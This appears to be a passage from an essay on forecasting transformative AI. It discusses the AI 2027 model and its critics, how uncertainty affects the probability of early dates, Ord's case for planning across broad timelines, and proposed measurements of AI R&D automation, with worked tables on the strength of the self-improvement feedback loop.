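The model's median date was misleadingly precise, since it moved by years whenever someone changed the model's structure. A weaker claim held up better. Lifland reported that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 stayed above 10 percent even for someone who rejected the disputed faster curve. Readers who remembered a serious possibility within three years therefore had little to revise, unlike readers who remembered a date.

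People who refuse to use such models still rely on guesses. Titotal was confident that a software-driven explosion would not work, a strong forecast for which the critique gave no probability or supporting argument. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, points out that someone who stays in their job because AI forecasts are unreliable is still acting on a forecast that little will change. Its author had already run the AI 2027 code with the chance of the disputed curve set to about zero, which was possible only because the model's guesses were public. Stating a guess does not make it more accurate, though, and an experienced forecaster's unexplained number could be closer to the truth than the output of a badly built model.

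### Whether ignorance favors late dates

People who agree that the evidence is weak often disagree about what follows from that. Some infer that transformative AI is probably far off, while Mowshowitz argues that uncertainty makes both slower and faster progress more likely. A reader objected that the possible errors are not symmetric, because a forecast that something will happen in two years can be at most two years too late but decades too early.

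The reader is right about the average. If the central forecast is one year and the uncertainty grows from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 either way, the average waiting time rises from 1.25 to 2.7 years. The median stays at one year. The effect on the probability of an early date depends on where the forecaster started:

| Central forecast | Chance within five years, uncertain by a factor of 3 | Chance within five years, uncertain by a factor of 10 |
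|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 87% |
| 30 years | 0.4% | 10% |

Ignorance by itself therefore favors neither early nor late dates, but it is a reason to be less confident in a confident forecast of either. Someone who had given the next five years almost no chance would raise that probability about 27-fold after admitting ignorance.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that there is too little evidence to determine when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a broad range of dates. According to a summary by the podcaster Wiblin, Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science was 2038, as of August 2026. Ord could not rule out its arrival within nine months, and stressed that broad uncertainty does not justify delay.

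Planning for a broad range of dates is hard because the best preparations for early and late dates can differ. *The practical value of flawed models* gives the example of someone who wants to work on AI policy. They might take a job in state government now if human-level AI is a few years away, but first spend years gaining expertise if it is 30 years away. A compromise could be poor in both cases. Suppose the early plan is worth 10 if AI arrives soon and 2 if it arrives late, while the patient plan is worth 1 and 6 in the same cases. The early plan is better whenever the chance of an early arrival exceeds 4/13, or about 31 percent. A forecast of 40 to 70 percent is vague but enough to favor the early plan, while a forecast of 20 to 40 percent leaves the choice open because it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

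A group can avoid some of this difficulty because its members can prepare for different dates. Ord therefore finds that uncertainty matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for one person's choice. Governments are less able to divide their efforts this way, and Ord concedes that in policy a false alarm might do more harm than a missed one, because it damages the credibility of the people who raised it.

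### Measurements that would narrow the range

Three published lists propose measurements. Ho and Whitfill want experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks AI companies for specific figures, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe 14 indicators. About half of the indicators mainly concern human oversight of AI research. The proposals that bear most on forecasts are these:

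| Measurement | Proposed by | Input it informs | Cost | Who has or could collect the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random computing budgets for researchers | Ho and Whitfill | how much a shortage of chips limits progress | high; lower with AI agents as the researchers | AI companies |
| Small-scale algorithms tested at full scale | Ho and Whitfill | how large useful experiments must be | very high | the few companies with enough chips |
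| Separate effects of data and algorithms | Ho and Whitfill | sources of past software progress | moderate at small scale | companies and universities |
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | growth in software efficiency, and so r | low | AI companies |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | r and the strength of the feedback loop | low, but commercially sensitive | AI companies |
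| Trial of better against weaker models | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | research gained from better AI | high | AI companies, with outside evaluators |
| Researchers' time by activity | Chan and colleagues | share of work that AI speeds up | moderate | AI companies |
| Teams with and without AI on the same tasks | Chan and colleagues | uplift, and human-only time for short tasks | high | companies and evaluators such as METR |

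The best value is probably the breakdown of spending. Companies already keep the accounts, and one missing figure could settle much of the argument about how strong the feedback loop is today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems that do research. It shows that if companies divide their budgets efficiently,

gain in research effort per index point ≈ γ × S

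where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI, and γ compares better AI with more copies of it. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. With the paper's other estimates, the strength of the loop depends on S as follows:

| Share of research spending on running AI | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
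|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.73 to 1.46 |

OpenAI reported that the share of its computing power going to coding models grew 100-fold, which could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Knowing the actual share would also help check staff surveys. A fourfold uplift implied a loop strength of 0.56, which on these figures requires a share between 29 and 57 percent. The estimate of γ is weak because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models, but researchers could update it using public tests.

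Figures for training compute would be nearly as cheap to publish, and would let researchers extend their estimates of r past 2024.

The trial comparing better and weaker models would cost more, but it would avoid a problem that spoiled METR's second trial, in which developers refused to work without AI. Using a model a few months old for half their tasks would be a much smaller sacrifice. If the models were four index points apart, the 15 percent gain per point that a self-sustaining loop needs would compound to a 1.75-fold gain, and the recent estimate of 9 percent would compound to a 1.41-fold gain. METR's 2025 trial, with 246 tasks, measured AI's effect to within about 17 percent either way, which would be just precise enough to tell the two apart. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are only one point apart, so a trial using them would need about 16 times as many tasks to distinguish the rates equally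 well. The trial would measure only individual uplift, not the gain in research effort.

Researchers outside the large companies could start Ho and Whitfill's experiment on data by training an old and a new algorithm on both an old and a new data set, using the same amount of computing power for each of the four runs. If most of the improvement came from the data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely. That result wouldn't settle whether one could happen in the future, because AI might become good at producing training data too.

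Companies have begun to publish some of the indicators. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee AI agents. OpenAI has reported the pace of experiments and how often agents need help on tasks of different lengths. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but neither company has said what values of these more detailed measures would trigger limits. Without values agreed in advance, people can argue over what each new figure means.

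Chan and colleagues warn that many of their indicators lag behind events, and that small changes could have large effects. By Amdahl's law, going from 98 to 99 percent automation could double the maximum speed of research, but the indicator would rise by only one percentage point. Headcount could also mislead by rising as automation increases, because companies may hire more people as long as a few essential tasks still need them. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan and colleagues want outside organizations to verify the figures and governments to set up confidential reporting.

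None of the three lists includes a direct measurement of how long humans would take to reach the milestones that matter without AI, even though this estimate may have the widest range in the forecast. The closest measurement compares teams with and without AI, but existing studies of this kind mostly use tasks that take hours or days. AI companies could extend the comparison to projects of several months while they still employ people who have recently done such work without AI.
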